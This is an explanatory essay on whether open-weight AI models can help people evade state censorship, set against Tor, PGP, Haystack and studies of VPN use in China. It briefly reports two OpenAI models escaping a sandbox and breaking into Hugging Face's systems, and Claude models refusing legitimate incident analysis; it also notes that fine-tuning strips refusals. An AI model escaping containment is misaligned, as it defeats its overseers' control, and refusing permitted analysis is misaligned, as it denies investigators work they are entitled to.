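# Open-weight AI models against censorship, and the risks of releasing them

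## What is an open-weight model, and how do governments control information?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. The most widely used are language models, which answer questions, translate, summarise documents and write code. A downloaded copy can run on its owner's computer without sending anything to the developer, so it could help people whose governments censor the internet and monitor what they read. Criminals, hackers and the censoring governments can also download these models.

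### Weights, and what people do with them

A language model is mostly a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output. During training, the developer runs a huge body of text through the model and adjusts the weights a little at a time so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. Further rounds teach it to follow instructions and refuse some requests. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, put the cost of training leading models at hundreds of millions of dollars. Using the finished weights costs far less, and anyone who has them and a program that can do the arithmetic has a working model.

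The developer of a closed model keeps its weights. People who use Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's ChatGPT send text over a network and get text back. Bengio and colleagues describe several degrees of access short of publishing the weights. Google kept its Flamingo model entirely in-house. Midjourney offers its image generator only through its own application, Anthropic lets other companies' software send requests to Claude, and OpenAI lets customers adapt GPT-5 without giving them the weights. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

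Most open-weight models are not open source, though people often call them that. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Definition 1.0* requires an open source AI system to come with all the necessary code, data and parameters, on legal terms that the organisation approves. Developers of open-weight models usually keep back the training data and training code. Meta's licence for Llama also restricts what users may do. Someone with only the weights can run and alter a model but cannot rebuild it from scratch or check directly what went into it.

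"Open" and "closed" describe who holds the weights, not where the model runs. A hosted model runs on someone else's computers, and users reach it over a network. DeepSeek publishes R1's weights but also runs a chat service, and anyone who types a question into that service sends it to DeepSeek, even though the weights are open. A local model is a downloaded copy running on a machine the user controls, so questions and answers need not leave that machine. It also keeps working when the connection fails, as Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) points out.

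People can make a downloaded model more useful by fine-tuning or quantizing it. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new data. It takes a small fraction of the original effort, and people use it to adapt models to minority languages, legal drafting or medical notes. It can also stop a model from refusing certain requests. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, so the model fits on smaller hardware but loses some accuracy.

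Brookings recounts an incident in July 2026 in which two OpenAI models escaped from their sandbox, a closed-off environment, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a large site for sharing AI models. Hugging Face's investigators first tried Claude Opus and Claude Fable, which refused much of the work because their safeguards did not distinguish analyzing an attack from launching one. The investigators then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, in a version that the American chipmaker Nvidia had quantized. Z.ai had no part in this decision, and nobody needed its permission.

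### What a developer gives up by publishing

A company that hosts its own closed model can scan what users ask, stop an answer before it reaches the screen, close the account of someone who keeps asking about nerve agents, fix a weakness for every user at once, or withdraw the model. If it publishes the weights, it can't do any of this with the copies that other people hold.

Developers can publish filters and monitoring tools along with the weights, but according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), anyone who has the files can trivially disable them. Fine-tuning can also undo the refusals trained into the model, and users have already produced thousands of open-weight text models specifically to switch safeguards off. Users get past the refusals of closed models with jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around the training. Someone who has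 downloaded a model has the stronger option of changing the model itself, and can do it unobserved.

After releasing a model's weights, the developer also cannot see how people use the model, and so has no way of knowing when someone uses it for fraud or worse. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists this loss of visibility among the main misuse risks. The developer can no longer ensure that the model's output is marked as AI-generated. The same framework gives one reason for less alarm about the largest models, which need so much hardware and expertise to run and fine-tune that the danger comes mainly from well-resourced groups. This offers little reassurance about capable models that are small enough to run cheaply.

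Developers cannot undo the release of an open-weight model. Hugging Face and similar sites can delete a model, and Bengio and colleagues think this stops many casual misusers, but anyone with a copy can keep using and sharing it. Developers can publish a corrected version, but they cannot make anyone install it. How much this matters depends on what the model can do. Bengio and colleagues accept that for models too weak to be dangerous, the benefits of publication may outweigh the added risk. They also estimated in February 2026 that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones, so a developer cannot assume that a published model is weak. The marginal risk of a release, meaning the harm it adds beyond what existing tools already allow, is hard to estimate in advance.

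### How states control information

Governments were controlling what people read and wrote online long before language models existed, and they do it by acting on networks, companies and individuals. *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026), the latest annual survey by the American non-profit Freedom House, reports that global internet freedom declined for the sixteenth year in a row in the twelve months to May 2026. *Age Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship Put Internet Freedom Under Pressure* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026) cites the survey's figure that only 9.1% of the world's internet users live in countries rated as free. That share is probably too low, because Freedom House paused its coverage of 34 countries and assessed only 38 this time, and free countries it did not assess cannot count towards the total.

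Network blocking interferes with the steps a device takes to reach a website. The device first looks up the site's numerical address in a directory, the domain name system, and then connects to that address through an internet provider. A censor can make the directory return a false address, or install equipment that examines passing traffic and cuts off unwanted connections, a technique called deep packet inspection. Democracies have used these methods too. *Censorship Chokepoints* (Zhang and Sastry, 2025) describes Spanish providers doing both around the Catalan independence referendum of 2017. China's national system, the Great Firewall, blocks thousands of domains, and Freedom House's *China* reports that authorities in Henan province have also built a regional blocking system.

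People usually get around such blocks with a virtual private network (VPN), which carries their traffic through an encrypted link to a computer elsewhere, so that the censor cannot see its real destination. Governments have therefore started blocking VPNs too. Freedom House's *Myanmar freedom on the net 2025* (2025) describes how the military there installed advanced packet inspection and used it to block VPNs. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026; China* (2026) cites leaked documents showing that a major Chinese company had exported Great Firewall technology to Myanmar and Pakistan. Kyrgyzstan took a simpler approach in 2025 and ordered every provider to send its international traffic through one state-run company.

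States also make companies censor for them. In China, social media firms typically hire the censors themselves, follow government direction on what to remove, and risk fines if they do not comply, as the political scientist Margaret Roberts explains in *Molly Roberts on Censored*. In early 2025, China's internet regulator announced that platforms had removed more than a million items in one campaign. In February 2026, India's elected government cut the time platforms have to take down anything the authorities flag from 36 hours to three. Critics there expect platforms with so little time to delete first and examine later.

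Identity rules link what people write online to who they are. China has required real-name registration for internet services since at least 2012, and in July 2025 it brought into force a national online ID, which users get by submitting official documents to the state. The government says this protects privacy because internet companies see less of users' personal information. Activists object that it gives the state more control and users less anonymity. Applications can also monitor their users directly. Zhang and Sastry cite the Chinese video network YY, whose chat function checked messages for banned words and, for some of those words, sent the message and the identities of its sender and recipient to the company's server.

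Once governments identify their critics, they can punish them. Chinese courts sentenced six activists to between 3 and 12 years in prison for organising an opposition party, on charges based mainly on their online activity. In August 2024, Chinese authorities cut off the journalist Gao Yu's home and mobile internet in retaliation for online commentary. After protests spread across Iran in January 2026, the authorities killed thousands of people and imprisoned around 50,000, some of whom had only posted in support.

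The bluntest method is an internet shutdown, in which a government deliberately cuts off access for a region or a whole country. Iran imposed a near-total shutdown for 20 days in January 2026. After the United States and Israel attacked in February, it began another that kept most of the population offline for about 88 days, the longest nationwide shutdown Freedom House has recorded. By May, Iranian telecommunications companies were selling "Internet Pro" packages with access to the global internet, at five times the ordinary price, to subscribers who agreed to surveillance. Russia has prepared for selective shutdowns with a register of approved services, including state media and the state messenger Max, which providers must keep running when they cut off everything else. During mobile shutdowns in May 2026, however, people reported that even registered sites had stopped working.

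### Fear, friction and flooding

Anyone with patience can get around much of this, but Roberts's *Censored* (2018), a study of China, argues that censorship works well enough when it merely makes information harder to reach. Roberts divides censorship into three mechanisms.

Fear means deterring people with the threat of punishment. In July 2026 Chinese police arrested the activist Zhang Yi for showing a photograph of the Dalai Lama, as Civicus Monitor's *China* reports, and anyone who hears of the case learns what not to show. But people must know a rule to obey it, and the rule shows them what the government wants to hide. Roberts compared pairs of similar social media posts where censors had deleted only one post in each pair. People whose posts were deleted were more likely than the others to keep posting about the same topic and to complain about censorship. The Chinese government therefore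 reserves fear largely for journalists, activists and other people with an audience.

Friction means making information take more time, money or trouble to get. Roberts (2014), in *Fear, Friction, and Flooding*, the dissertation behind the book, gives the example of Google. After Google stopped censoring its Chinese search results in 2010, the government slowed its services, and connections to Gmail succeeded only about a quarter of the time. Google's share of the Chinese search market fell from almost a quarter in 2010 to 3% in 2013. Slowness was probably not the only cause, since a large Chinese telecom company also dropped Google search from its platform, and some observers thought that the local rival Baidu was already winning. But most of the young Gmail users Roberts interviewed that summer had switched to Chinese providers, and many did not know that the government had caused the delays.

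Flooding means hiding a subject among large amounts of other material. For example, when residents complain online about a local scandal, paid commenters can fill the forum with cheerful posts about something else. Roberts analysed leaked emails from a local propaganda department, which show that the aim was to keep arguments from starting and that some of the posts were irrelevant.

A 2015 survey of Chinese city dwellers shows how little friction it takes to keep people from censored information. Only 5% had ever got around the Great Firewall. Most of the others said that doing so was inconvenient, that they did not know how or that they had no need, and few mentioned fear. People make the effort when they want something badly enough. When China blocked Instagram in 2014, many users turned to VPNs, through which they also found Twitter and Wikipedia. Crises also lead more people to get around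 censorship. Roberts measured access to information and makes no strong claim about opinions or protest. The survey is also more than a decade old, and Iran's 88 days offline went far beyond friction. Still, friction also affects downloadable models, since people must hear of one, find a copy and set it up.

Blocking, platform rules and shutdowns work by cutting a connection or giving orders to a company. A model already stored on someone's own computer doesn't need a connection or a company to run, so the state cannot switch it off. Nobody else can either, including a developer who later learns that the model helps people build weapons.

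## What did earlier circumvention tools achieve, and what harm came with them?

Since the early 1990s, programmers have given away software that helps people get around government controls, and as with open-weight AI models, they could not take all of it back. Researchers have since studied how people used it. Two economists gave students in Beijing uncensored internet access and logged which sites they visited. Other researchers counted how many users of Tor, an anonymity network, visit the part of it where drug dealers and child abusers trade.

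### Who built the tools, and who paid for them

Tor began as a project at the US Naval Research Laboratory. In the mid-1990s, researchers there wanted government staff abroad to be able to communicate without revealing themselves, even over networks that foreign governments controlled. Their method, onion routing, wraps a user's traffic in three layers of encryption and sends it in turn through three relays, which are servers that volunteers run around the world. Each relay removes one layer, which reveals only where to send the traffic next. No single relay can identify both the user and the site they are visiting.

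This protection depends on other people using the network. If Tor carried only the Navy's traffic, anyone seen using it would obviously work for the Navy, so the developers opened it to the public in the early 2000s. *Infrastructural power*, a study of Tor, explains that a larger and more diverse crowd gives everyone in it better anonymity. A journalist in Tehran is therefore safer when many other people use Tor for different reasons, and some of those people are criminals.

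Psiphon, which came from the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab in 2006, relied at first on personal trust. Someone in a free country ran the program on a home computer and gave a login to a friend behind a firewall, who then browsed through that computer. Censors had no public address to block, but users needed a friend abroad. Psiphon later became an app that connects to a large, changing pool of servers and tries several kinds of connection until one works.

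The US government paid for much of this work. The State Department and the agency that oversees Voice of America funded both Tor and Psiphon, and in 2012 the Open Technology Fund began supporting such tools with public money. In March 2025 the Trump administration moved to cancel the fund's grant, and the fund sued. These tools run on servers that have to be paid for every month, so they depend on their funders for as long as people use them.

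Nobody knows how many people these tools reach. One measurement in 2018 put Tor's users at about eight million a day, four times the earlier estimate. ChinaFile's *Evading the Locknet* cites estimates from 2015 and 2018 that about 30% of China's internet users used such tools, far above the 5% in the survey of city dwellers. ChinaFile warns that many such estimates rest on small samples or online surveys, or come with no explanation of the method. The Chinese government began a crackdown on VPNs in 2017, so neither figure is a good guide to current use.

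### Free access for students in Beijing

The best evidence on what a circumvention tool does for an ordinary person comes from an experiment that Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, ran at two universities in Beijing between November 2015 and April 2017. They recruited 1,807 undergraduates without mentioning censorship. Of these, 331 already had a circumvention tool, and the economists set them aside as a comparison group. They then divided the other 1,476 at random:

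| Group | Students | Free tool for 18 months | Encouragement to read foreign news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 185 | No | No |
| Encouragement only | 328 | No | Yes |
| Access only | 313 | Yes | No |
| Access and encouragement | 650 | Yes | Yes |

The tool was one of the best on the Chinese market. It cost $25 a month, took under a minute to set up and then ran by itself. For the first two months of encouragement, students received newsletters telling them about blocked foreign news sites. For the next two, they could take four short quizzes and earn $2.50 for each correct answer, which they could find within minutes on the front page of the *New York Times* Chinese edition. In the group that received encouragement without the tool, Chen and Yang found that the newsletters and quizzes alone did not change students' opinions.

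Access alone had almost no effect on political knowledge. Only 55% of the access-only students activated the tool, despite repeated reminders. By comparison, 86% of students who won a free subscription to a Chinese video service at the same time activated it within a week, so students were not simply ignoring emailed offers. The access-only students who actively used the tool spent about 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, mostly sites such as Google, YouTube and Facebook. Fewer than 5% of them regularly visited foreign news sites, and that share did not rise over time.

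The newsletters made no difference to this, but the quizzes did. Among students given both the tool and encouragement, those who activated the tool spent 5.6 minutes a week on the *New York Times* site during the quiz period, and they went on reading after the payments stopped. Across the whole group, including students who never activated the tool, encouragement added 3.4 minutes a week. For comparison, paying American subscribers spent only about 13 minutes a week on the site. The students' reading time rose by 157% in the week when the Panama Papers, a leak about offshore companies, became public.

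What the students read changed their knowledge and opinions. At the final survey, Chen and Yang asked seven questions about recent events that Chinese media had not covered, and students with both the tool and encouragement got 0.9 more right than the others. Their trust in the central government was 1.58 points lower on a ten-point scale. They also predicted lower economic growth on a question that offered money for accuracy. About 21% of the other students planned to apply to graduate schools abroad, and the share was 13.5 percentage points higher among students with access and encouragement. They were no more likely to report having protested.

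Knowing more did not always make the same students more accurate. They became too pessimistic about the Chinese stock market and too optimistic about American growth. Chen and Yang caution that moving closer to the views of existing VPN users need not mean moving closer to the truth.

When the free subscription ran out, the economists offered to renew it for $4.50 a month. About 23% of the students with access and encouragement paid. Including those who meant to buy a different tool, 52% planned to keep some way around the firewall, though they had shown no interest 18 months earlier. Many students given access without encouragement also wanted to keep their connection even though they hardly ever read foreign news, so some of the demand was clearly for Google and entertainment.

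Chen and Yang think the main obstacle was students' belief that foreign news had little to add. Before the experiment, more than 99% of the students knew about censorship, but many underestimated how much it kept from them. Fear seems a weaker explanation, since a payment of $2.50 would hardly persuade a frightened person to read the *New York Times*. That conclusion may not hold for China today. The experiment preceded the crackdown on VPNs that began in 2017, and the students attended two elite universities, the better of which had 22% of its students already using a circumvention tool. About a quarter of the participants dropped out before the final survey, though at similar rates in every group.

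Knowledge of censored news did not spread far among students. If one student read foreign news and knew about a censored event, a roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to know about it too. Chen and Yang used this finding in a simple model and concluded that the government could let many more students have free access without uncensored news reaching the whole student body. The result would change if every student were also encouraged to read foreign news. Yang described the practical lesson to the American Economic Association: "We need to tell people where to look."

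### When people go looking by themselves

Governments sometimes give people a reason to get a VPN, as China did when it blocked Instagram without warning on 29 September 2014, the third day of large protests in Hong Kong. Hobbs and Roberts (2017), in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, studied what happened next. They used posts that users had tagged with a location in mainland China, because anyone still posting from there had to be using a circumvention tool.

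When China blocked Instagram, the number of people posting each day in Hobbs and Roberts's sample fell by 47%, from 6,368 to 3,376. Many of those who stayed seem to have got their first VPN that day. VPN Express rose from the 1,229th most downloaded iPhone app in China on 28 September to the sixth a day later. Hobbs and Roberts estimate that 8 to 16 million people got around the firewall to keep using Instagram, a rough figure that depends on how many users tag their posts.

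When China blocked Instagram, people who used a VPN to get back to it could also reach everything else the firewall blocked. Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect. New Twitter accounts from mainland China jumped by more than 600% on the day of the block. Almost 80% of the first accounts the new users followed belonged to entertainers or sports figures, yet within about a day they were mentioning Hong Kong politics as often as existing users did. Views of blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia pages also rose, including pages on the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown.

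They expect the effect only when a block is sudden, the blocked service has no good local substitute and the authorities rarely punish people for evading the block. China restricted Google gradually, as described above, so it did not meet the first condition. The government also acted soon after VPN use rose, apparently in response. By January 2015 it had upgraded the firewall, and VPN users were complaining of disruption.

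A crisis can also increase circumvention without a new block. *COVID-19 increased censorship circumvention and access to sensitive topics in China* (Chang, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) covers the weeks after the lockdown of Wuhan in January 2020. The number of people posting on Twitter in Chinese from mainland China rose by up to 40% at first, then settled about 10% above its old level. In Hubei, the province around Wuhan, it doubled and was still double a month later. Daily views of Chinese-language Wikipedia rose from about 12.8 million in December 2019 to 14.7 million in the spring.

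People first wanted news about the virus, but they also read about banned history and past leaders and followed exiled dissidents. To check whether lockdown boredom could explain this, Chang and colleagues looked at Wikipedia in Italian, German, Persian and Russian, which the governments concerned did not block. Readers there also viewed more pages during their own outbreaks, but they did not turn to sensitive political subjects in the same way. The researchers do not know what the Chinese readers concluded from their reading. Western media at the time also carried plenty of bad news about how democracies were handling the virus.

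Circumvention tools mattered more directly in late 2022, after a deadly fire in Urumqi set off protests against China's COVID restrictions. According to Freedom House, many people got around the firewall to share information about the protests on Twitter and Instagram. People who already had a VPN could tell others about a protest once it had begun, even though reading the news had not turned the Beijing students into protesters.

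### Haystack

A bad circumvention tool can be worse than none. After Iran's disputed election in June 2009, a young American programmer, Austin Heap, announced Haystack, a program meant to get Iranians past their government's filters while hiding their identities. Heap told Index on Censorship that the only way to disable it was to disable the entire internet. The press praised Haystack enthusiastically. In March 2010, HuffPost recounts, Secretary of State Hillary Clinton announced that the US government had licensed its export to Iran.

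Almost no outsider had examined Haystack. About two dozen Iranians were testing it when, in September 2010, the writer Evgeny Morozov began asking in public how it worked. Heap thought only the testers had copies, but the security researcher Jacob Appelbaum and others got one and found serious flaws in about an afternoon. The Irish Times' *Coders lose their way in bid to hide needle in Haystack*, by the journalist Danny O'Brien, who was involved, reports that the distributed software was very different from the system its makers had designed, and far more dangerous to dissidents than other circumvention software. Appelbaum could also still connect through Haystack after Heap had said the service was off.

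Accounts differ on whether the program worked. HuffPost says that it could not get through the Iranian firewall, while The Irish Times says that the test version did, by taking shortcuts that made it unsafe. The Irish Times account is probably better because O'Brien was closer to the analysis. The developer withdrew the program and, as CBS News' *Anti-Censorship Tool for Iranians Withdrawn, Security Flaws Cited* reports, asked anyone with a copy to stop using it.

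Because of the secrecy around Haystack, O'Brien and Appelbaum could not usefully explain its flaws to users without also showing the Iranian government how to exploit them, so they kept their warnings vague. Nobody has publicly traced an arrest to Haystack, but that may be luck, since so few people had it.

Tor's developers publish their code and invite attacks on it, which is a good part of why dissidents can trust Tor more than they could have trusted Haystack. Users in Iran could see whether a blocked page loaded, but had no way to tell whether the police could see who had loaded it. Haystack is also an early example of a restricted release that spread, since the program reached people outside a circle of about two dozen testers.

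### What Tor hides

Tor protects websites as well as readers. An onion service, also called a hidden service, is a site inside the Tor network. Tor hides the server's location from both visitors and the police. Newspapers have used onion services to give readers in censored countries a safer way to reach their sites, but these services also suit people who sell drugs or share images of child abuse.

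Jardine, Lindner and Owenson (2020), in *The potential harms of the Tor anonymity network*, tried to estimate how much of Tor's use is harmful. They collected data from entry nodes, the first relays in the chain. An entry node can see a user's internet address, and so their country, but not what they are reading. The researchers could still tell whether a user was connecting to an onion service, which they counted as probably harmful, or to an ordinary website, which they counted as probably harmless.

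On an average day in an average country, about 6.7% of Tor users connected to onion services. The share was 7.8% in countries Freedom House rated free, 6.7% in partly free ones and 4.8% in those rated not free. Lindner, in *Which Countries Visit the Most Hidden Services Sites?*, reports that Iran, Russia and China have some of the largest numbers of Tor users, and that the overwhelming majority of them visit ordinary websites. Some small free countries, such as New Zealand, have unusually high shares visiting onion services, but few Tor users in total.

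These percentages are averages over countries and days, so a day in Liechtenstein counts as much as a day in the United States. Applying 6.7% to eight million daily users gives only a crude guess of about half a million people.

The Tor Project, the non-profit that maintains Tor, objected to the study's whole classification. Its director at the time, Isabela Bagueros, pointed out that Facebook, the BBC and the *New York Times* all ran onion services, and that the study would count visits to them as harmful. The study also misses some harmful use, because people can use Tor to break into ordinary websites or harass others on them. Lindner accepts that both categories are mixed, but replies that most onion traffic clearly goes to content that is bad for society. Lindner is less worried about adults buying marijuana than about weapons, malware and child abuse material.

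The other half of the measure is also a problem, because it treats ordinary browsing in a repressive country as a benefit. Some of it surely is, but the Beijing students with free access spent their time on Google and YouTube, and about 77% of the men and 62% of the women in that study used the tool at least once to look at pornography. The Tor study is fairly convincing evidence that people in free countries are more likely to use Tor for onion services, but much weaker evidence of how much good Tor does.

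A low percentage can still mean a lot of harm. *Investigating child sexual abuse material availability, searches, and users* (Nurmi, Paju and colleagues, 2024) examined 176,683 onion addresses from 2018 to 2023 and found that about a fifth of the sites shared child sexual abuse material. It also found that users were looking for such material in 11.1% of 110 million search sessions on Ahmia, a search engine for onion sites. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection says that since 2017 it has identified more than 29.9 million images and videos of abuse or suspected abuse that users could reach through onion services. The files were on ordinary file-hosting sites, and people used Tor to share the links.

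The centre argues that distribution on this scale would be impossible without Tor's hidden communities, and that Tor's design leaves the authorities with nobody but the Tor Project to send a removal notice to. Supporters of Tor see the campaign as an attack on privacy. The security engineer Alec Muffett called Canadian critics who wrote in *The Guardian* in 2025 propagandists, and noted that the newspaper has its own onion address. That is a fair point, but the existence of respectable onion sites does not answer the centre's evidence or help the children in the images.

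Some of this harm can be reduced without shutting down Tor. Nurmi and colleagues tested the 26 most popular Tor search engines and found that 21 returned abuse material, while five tried to block it. Three prominent ones show links to self-help programmes when users search for it. In a survey of people who had searched for the material, 48.1% of respondents said they wanted to stop using it. Search engine operators can therefore add safeguards even on a network built to resist control.

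### PGP and the export rules

In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a free program that let anyone with a home computer encrypt files and email. Friends posted it online, and within days people abroad had copies. This was a legal problem because the US government classed strong encryption as a munition, which required a licence to export.

In practice the government readily licensed mass-market software only if its keys were short, about 40 bits. A key is a secret number, and each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities an attacker must try. PGP used 128-bit keys, which have 2^88 times as many possibilities as 40-bit keys. In 1995 a French student broke a 40-bit key in eight days with about 120 workstations.

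US Customs opened a criminal investigation of Zimmermann in 1993. Officials feared that strong encryption would help spies, criminals and terrorists, and prevent American intelligence agencies from reading foreign messages. Zimmermann's supporters answered that opponents of dictatorships needed PGP most. Zimmermann told a Senate committee in 1996 that human rights groups were using it to protect witnesses in countries including Burma and Guatemala. Nobody could measure the benefits against the harms, because Zimmermann had no way of knowing who used the program.

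The rules also became hard to defend. They covered software but not printed books, so in 1995 MIT Press published PGP's entire source code as a book. Two years later, volunteers in Europe legally rebuilt a newer version by scanning thousands of printed pages. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, sued the government, and a federal appeals panel held in 1999 that the rules violated free speech. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but in 2000 another appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects source code.

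Prosecutors dropped the case against Zimmermann in January 1996 without charges. That November, President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the less strict commercial one, and in January 2000 the government let people publish encryption source code online if they notified it. Arguments about dissidents probably mattered less to these changes than commercial pressure and the fact that Zimmermann's program had already spread worldwide. Online shops and banks needed strong encryption, and American software firms were losing sales to foreign rivals.

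To satisfy the export restrictions, software makers had built weak "export-grade" encryption into their products, and some of it stayed there long after the rules changed. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick many websites and browsers into using it, which exposed connections that should have been secure.

### How far the comparison with AI models goes

The Beijing experiment suggests that giving people a circumvention tool does not necessarily lead to dissent. Another way to get uncensored information will not change much if citizens do not think the information is worth having. A language model may have an advantage because people want one for ordinary reasons such as homework and translation. Someone who got a model to write emails could also ask it about Tiananmen, much as Instagram users came across banned pages on Wikipedia, but the model might not answer honestly.

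A model is a poor substitute for a newspaper, however. The students read most when news broke, and the Hong Kong and COVID cases also centered on recent events. A model running offline has no information about events after its training unless someone supplies it. A VPN gives access to current news but needs a working connection, so VPNs were little use to most Iranians during the shutdowns of 2026.

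A published model resembles PGP much more than Tor in how little control anyone has over it after release. Once people had copies of PGP, neither Zimmermann nor the US government could do anything about them. Export rules slowed the spread of strong encryption in commercial products, but did not keep PGP, which was free, from anyone determined to have it. Tor is a running network, and the people who run its relays and search engines can still change how it works.

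Tor also needs many different kinds of users to protect any of them. Its developers could not limit it to dissidents, because using it would then have identified someone to the police as a dissident. A model running on a laptop, by contrast, gives its owner the same answers however many people have it. This weakens, but does not eliminate, the argument that protecting some users requires giving the model to everyone. If only activists received the model, police who found it on a laptop would have reason to suspect the owner was an activist.

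The comparison fails most seriously when the user has bad intentions. Tor can hide a drug dealer and PGP can encrypt the dealer's records, but the dealer still needs to find the drugs, and neither tool teaches anyone chemistry. A capable language model can explain a procedure, correct the user's mistakes and write working code, so it may let people do things they could not have done before. It can also help censors in these ways, while a VPN helps them very little.

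The 6.7% figure for Tor cannot simply be applied to AI, even if it measured misuse perfectly. The fraction of users who do harm makes some sense as a measure for Tor, because most of the harm adds up from many people buying, selling and sharing. For a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, even a tiny fraction would be too many, and the important question is how much the model adds to what that person could already do. PGP's critics made a similar argument about terrorists, and societies turned out to be able to live with strong encryption. But encryption also protects the banks, hospitals and governments that an attacker might target. An AI model can help defenders too, for example by finding flaws in software, but that doesn't protect people against a pathogen.

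## What does a model on your own computer protect that an online chatbot does not?

A VPN or Tor can hide which website someone is visiting, but the website still receives whatever they type. People tell an online chatbot a great deal, because they have to explain what they are doing to get useful advice. If the model runs on their own computer, no company receives what they type.

In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (2026), an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, Alex Gladstein imagines a woman, perhaps in Iran, India or Thailand, who has one night to plan a protest for the next day and only AI to help her. Gladstein is chief strategy officer of the Human Rights Foundation, a New York non-profit that supports dissidents. If the woman uses ChatGPT or Claude, Gladstein warns, her plans could reach the authorities and put her life in danger. In this scenario, she instead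 downloads an open-weight assistant, plans the protest in private and gets the word out before dawn.

Suppose she asks how to lead 500 people from a university to a ministry when the police will probably close the bridge between them.

### If she asks an online chatbot

She will usually need an account, which requires an email address or a phone number. In many countries people must show identity documents to get a phone number, so the number can be traced to her name. If she pays for the service, her bank card can be too. Gladstein says closed models generally require a card from a trustworthy bank, which excludes billions of people. That is true of the paid plans, but ChatGPT and Claude also have free versions with tighter limits.

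Encryption hides her question to the chatbot from her internet provider, but the provider can normally see which service she connected to and when. If she uses a VPN, the provider sees only that she is using one.

The chatbot company receives the question in readable form and can keep it along with the answer. OpenAI showed in February 2026 how much it can learn from such records. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) covers OpenAI's account of a user linked to Chinese law enforcement, who had asked ChatGPT to help plan an online campaign against Japan's prime minister and to edit status reports on other covert operations. OpenAI concluded that Chinese law enforcement was running a large, sustained effort to suppress dissent. Here, OpenAI's ability to read chats helped dissidents, but it could read the protest plan just as easily.

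She may reveal more than her question if she uses an agent, a program that lets a model carry out tasks such as editing files or sending email. In *HRF's AI for Individual Rights Newsletter #6* (2026), the Human Rights Foundation praised Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but warned activists that the provider may be able to see their computer files as well as their queries. If she keeps a list of the protest's stewards in the folder the agent is working in, the provider could receive that too.

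Gladstein also worries that rogue employees or spies could steal users' data from the companies. The companies' transparency reports don't measure this risk, because they count only formal requests from governments.

The country where a chatbot runs matters as much as the company that runs it. The eleventh edition of the foundation's newsletter (2026) warned that anyone using the web version of GLM-5.2, the Chinese model that Hugging Face's investigators ran themselves, sends their data to servers in China. The Chinese state can then legally compel the developer to hand it over. Russia has proposed similar access to foreign services. *HRF's AI for Individual Rights Newsletter #9* (2026) reported that Russia's digital ministry wanted to block chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude unless they ran on state-controlled infrastructure.

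### What the companies hand over

Governments can also ask the company for her records. OpenAI publishes how many such requests it receives, most recently on its *Trust & transparency* page. It counts requests for content (what users typed and what ChatGPT answered) separately from requests for other account data. The table shows the counts for three half-year periods.

| Period | Non-content requests | Content requests | Emergency requests |
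|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

Content requests rose about elevenfold in 18 months, but ChatGPT also gained many users, so the risk to each user grew less. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 content requests, which affected 84 accounts. It also disclosed data for 146 of the 224 non-content requests and one of the ten emergency requests. A year earlier, OpenAI had disclosed content from 17 accounts.

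Anthropic receives far fewer requests. In the second half of 2025, it received two content requests, covering eight accounts, and 20 non-content requests. It provided data for both content requests and seven of the non-content requests. It also received seven preservation requests, covering 29 accounts. These ask a company to keep data it might otherwise delete while investigators seek the legal authority to see it, so deleting a chat may not protect the user if such a request arrives first.

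These numbers are tiny for services that hundreds of millions of people use. They are less reassuring for a protest organiser, because governments choose whose records to ask for. The totals also combine every kind of case, so they do not show how many requests concerned politics.

Under a policy that took effect in January 2026, OpenAI discloses user data to governments only if they have valid legal process consistent with international human rights norms, or if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. On paper this rules out an Iranian request for a protest organiser's chats, and Iran has little leverage over a company that does no business there. India has more, because American AI companies have many customers there and an Indian court can issue a formal order. The police could also try to meet the second condition by describing a planned protest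 as a danger to life.

OpenAI's privacy policy is looser. The version for users outside the main regulated markets, as copied by the policy tracker ConductAtlas, allows the company to share information about how people use its services with government authorities and "industry peers", in compliance with the law. Private parties can ask for records too. OpenAI (2026) promises in its guidance on civil subpoenas to notify users before it discloses anything, where this is legally possible and appropriate. This warning might give the organiser time to object or to leave the country.

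Gladstein argues that AI companies comply with government requests to stay in business in some countries, and cites their transparency reports. The reports show that companies comply with many requests, but the published counts do not show that OpenAI or Anthropic has given a dissident's chats to an authoritarian government. The company can read the woman's question, as Gladstein says, but her own government may not be able to get it.

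### If she asks a model on her laptop

Someone who has downloaded a model can use it without an account or bank card. Their questions stay on their computer, so no company has a copy that a court could demand or a spy could steal. The model also keeps working during an internet shutdown. The Human Rights Foundation has published a lesson in which its technical lead for AI, Justin Moon, teaches the exiled Burmese activist Win Ko Ko Aung to run models with a free program called Ollama. The foundation also recommends small local models for narrower jobs, such as translating between 55 languages offline with Google's TranslateGemma.

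The table compares who might find out about her plan in each case.

| Who might find out | Online chatbot | Model on her laptop |
|---|---|---|
| The company, its staff and anyone who breaks into its systems | Can read the question and answer | Receive nothing |
| A government that sends the company a legal order | May get what the company has kept | Has no company to order |
| Her internet provider | Can see that she uses the service, unless she uses a VPN | May see the download, but not what she asks |
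| Police who seize her laptop | Can read her chat history if she is still logged in | Can find the model and any saved chats |
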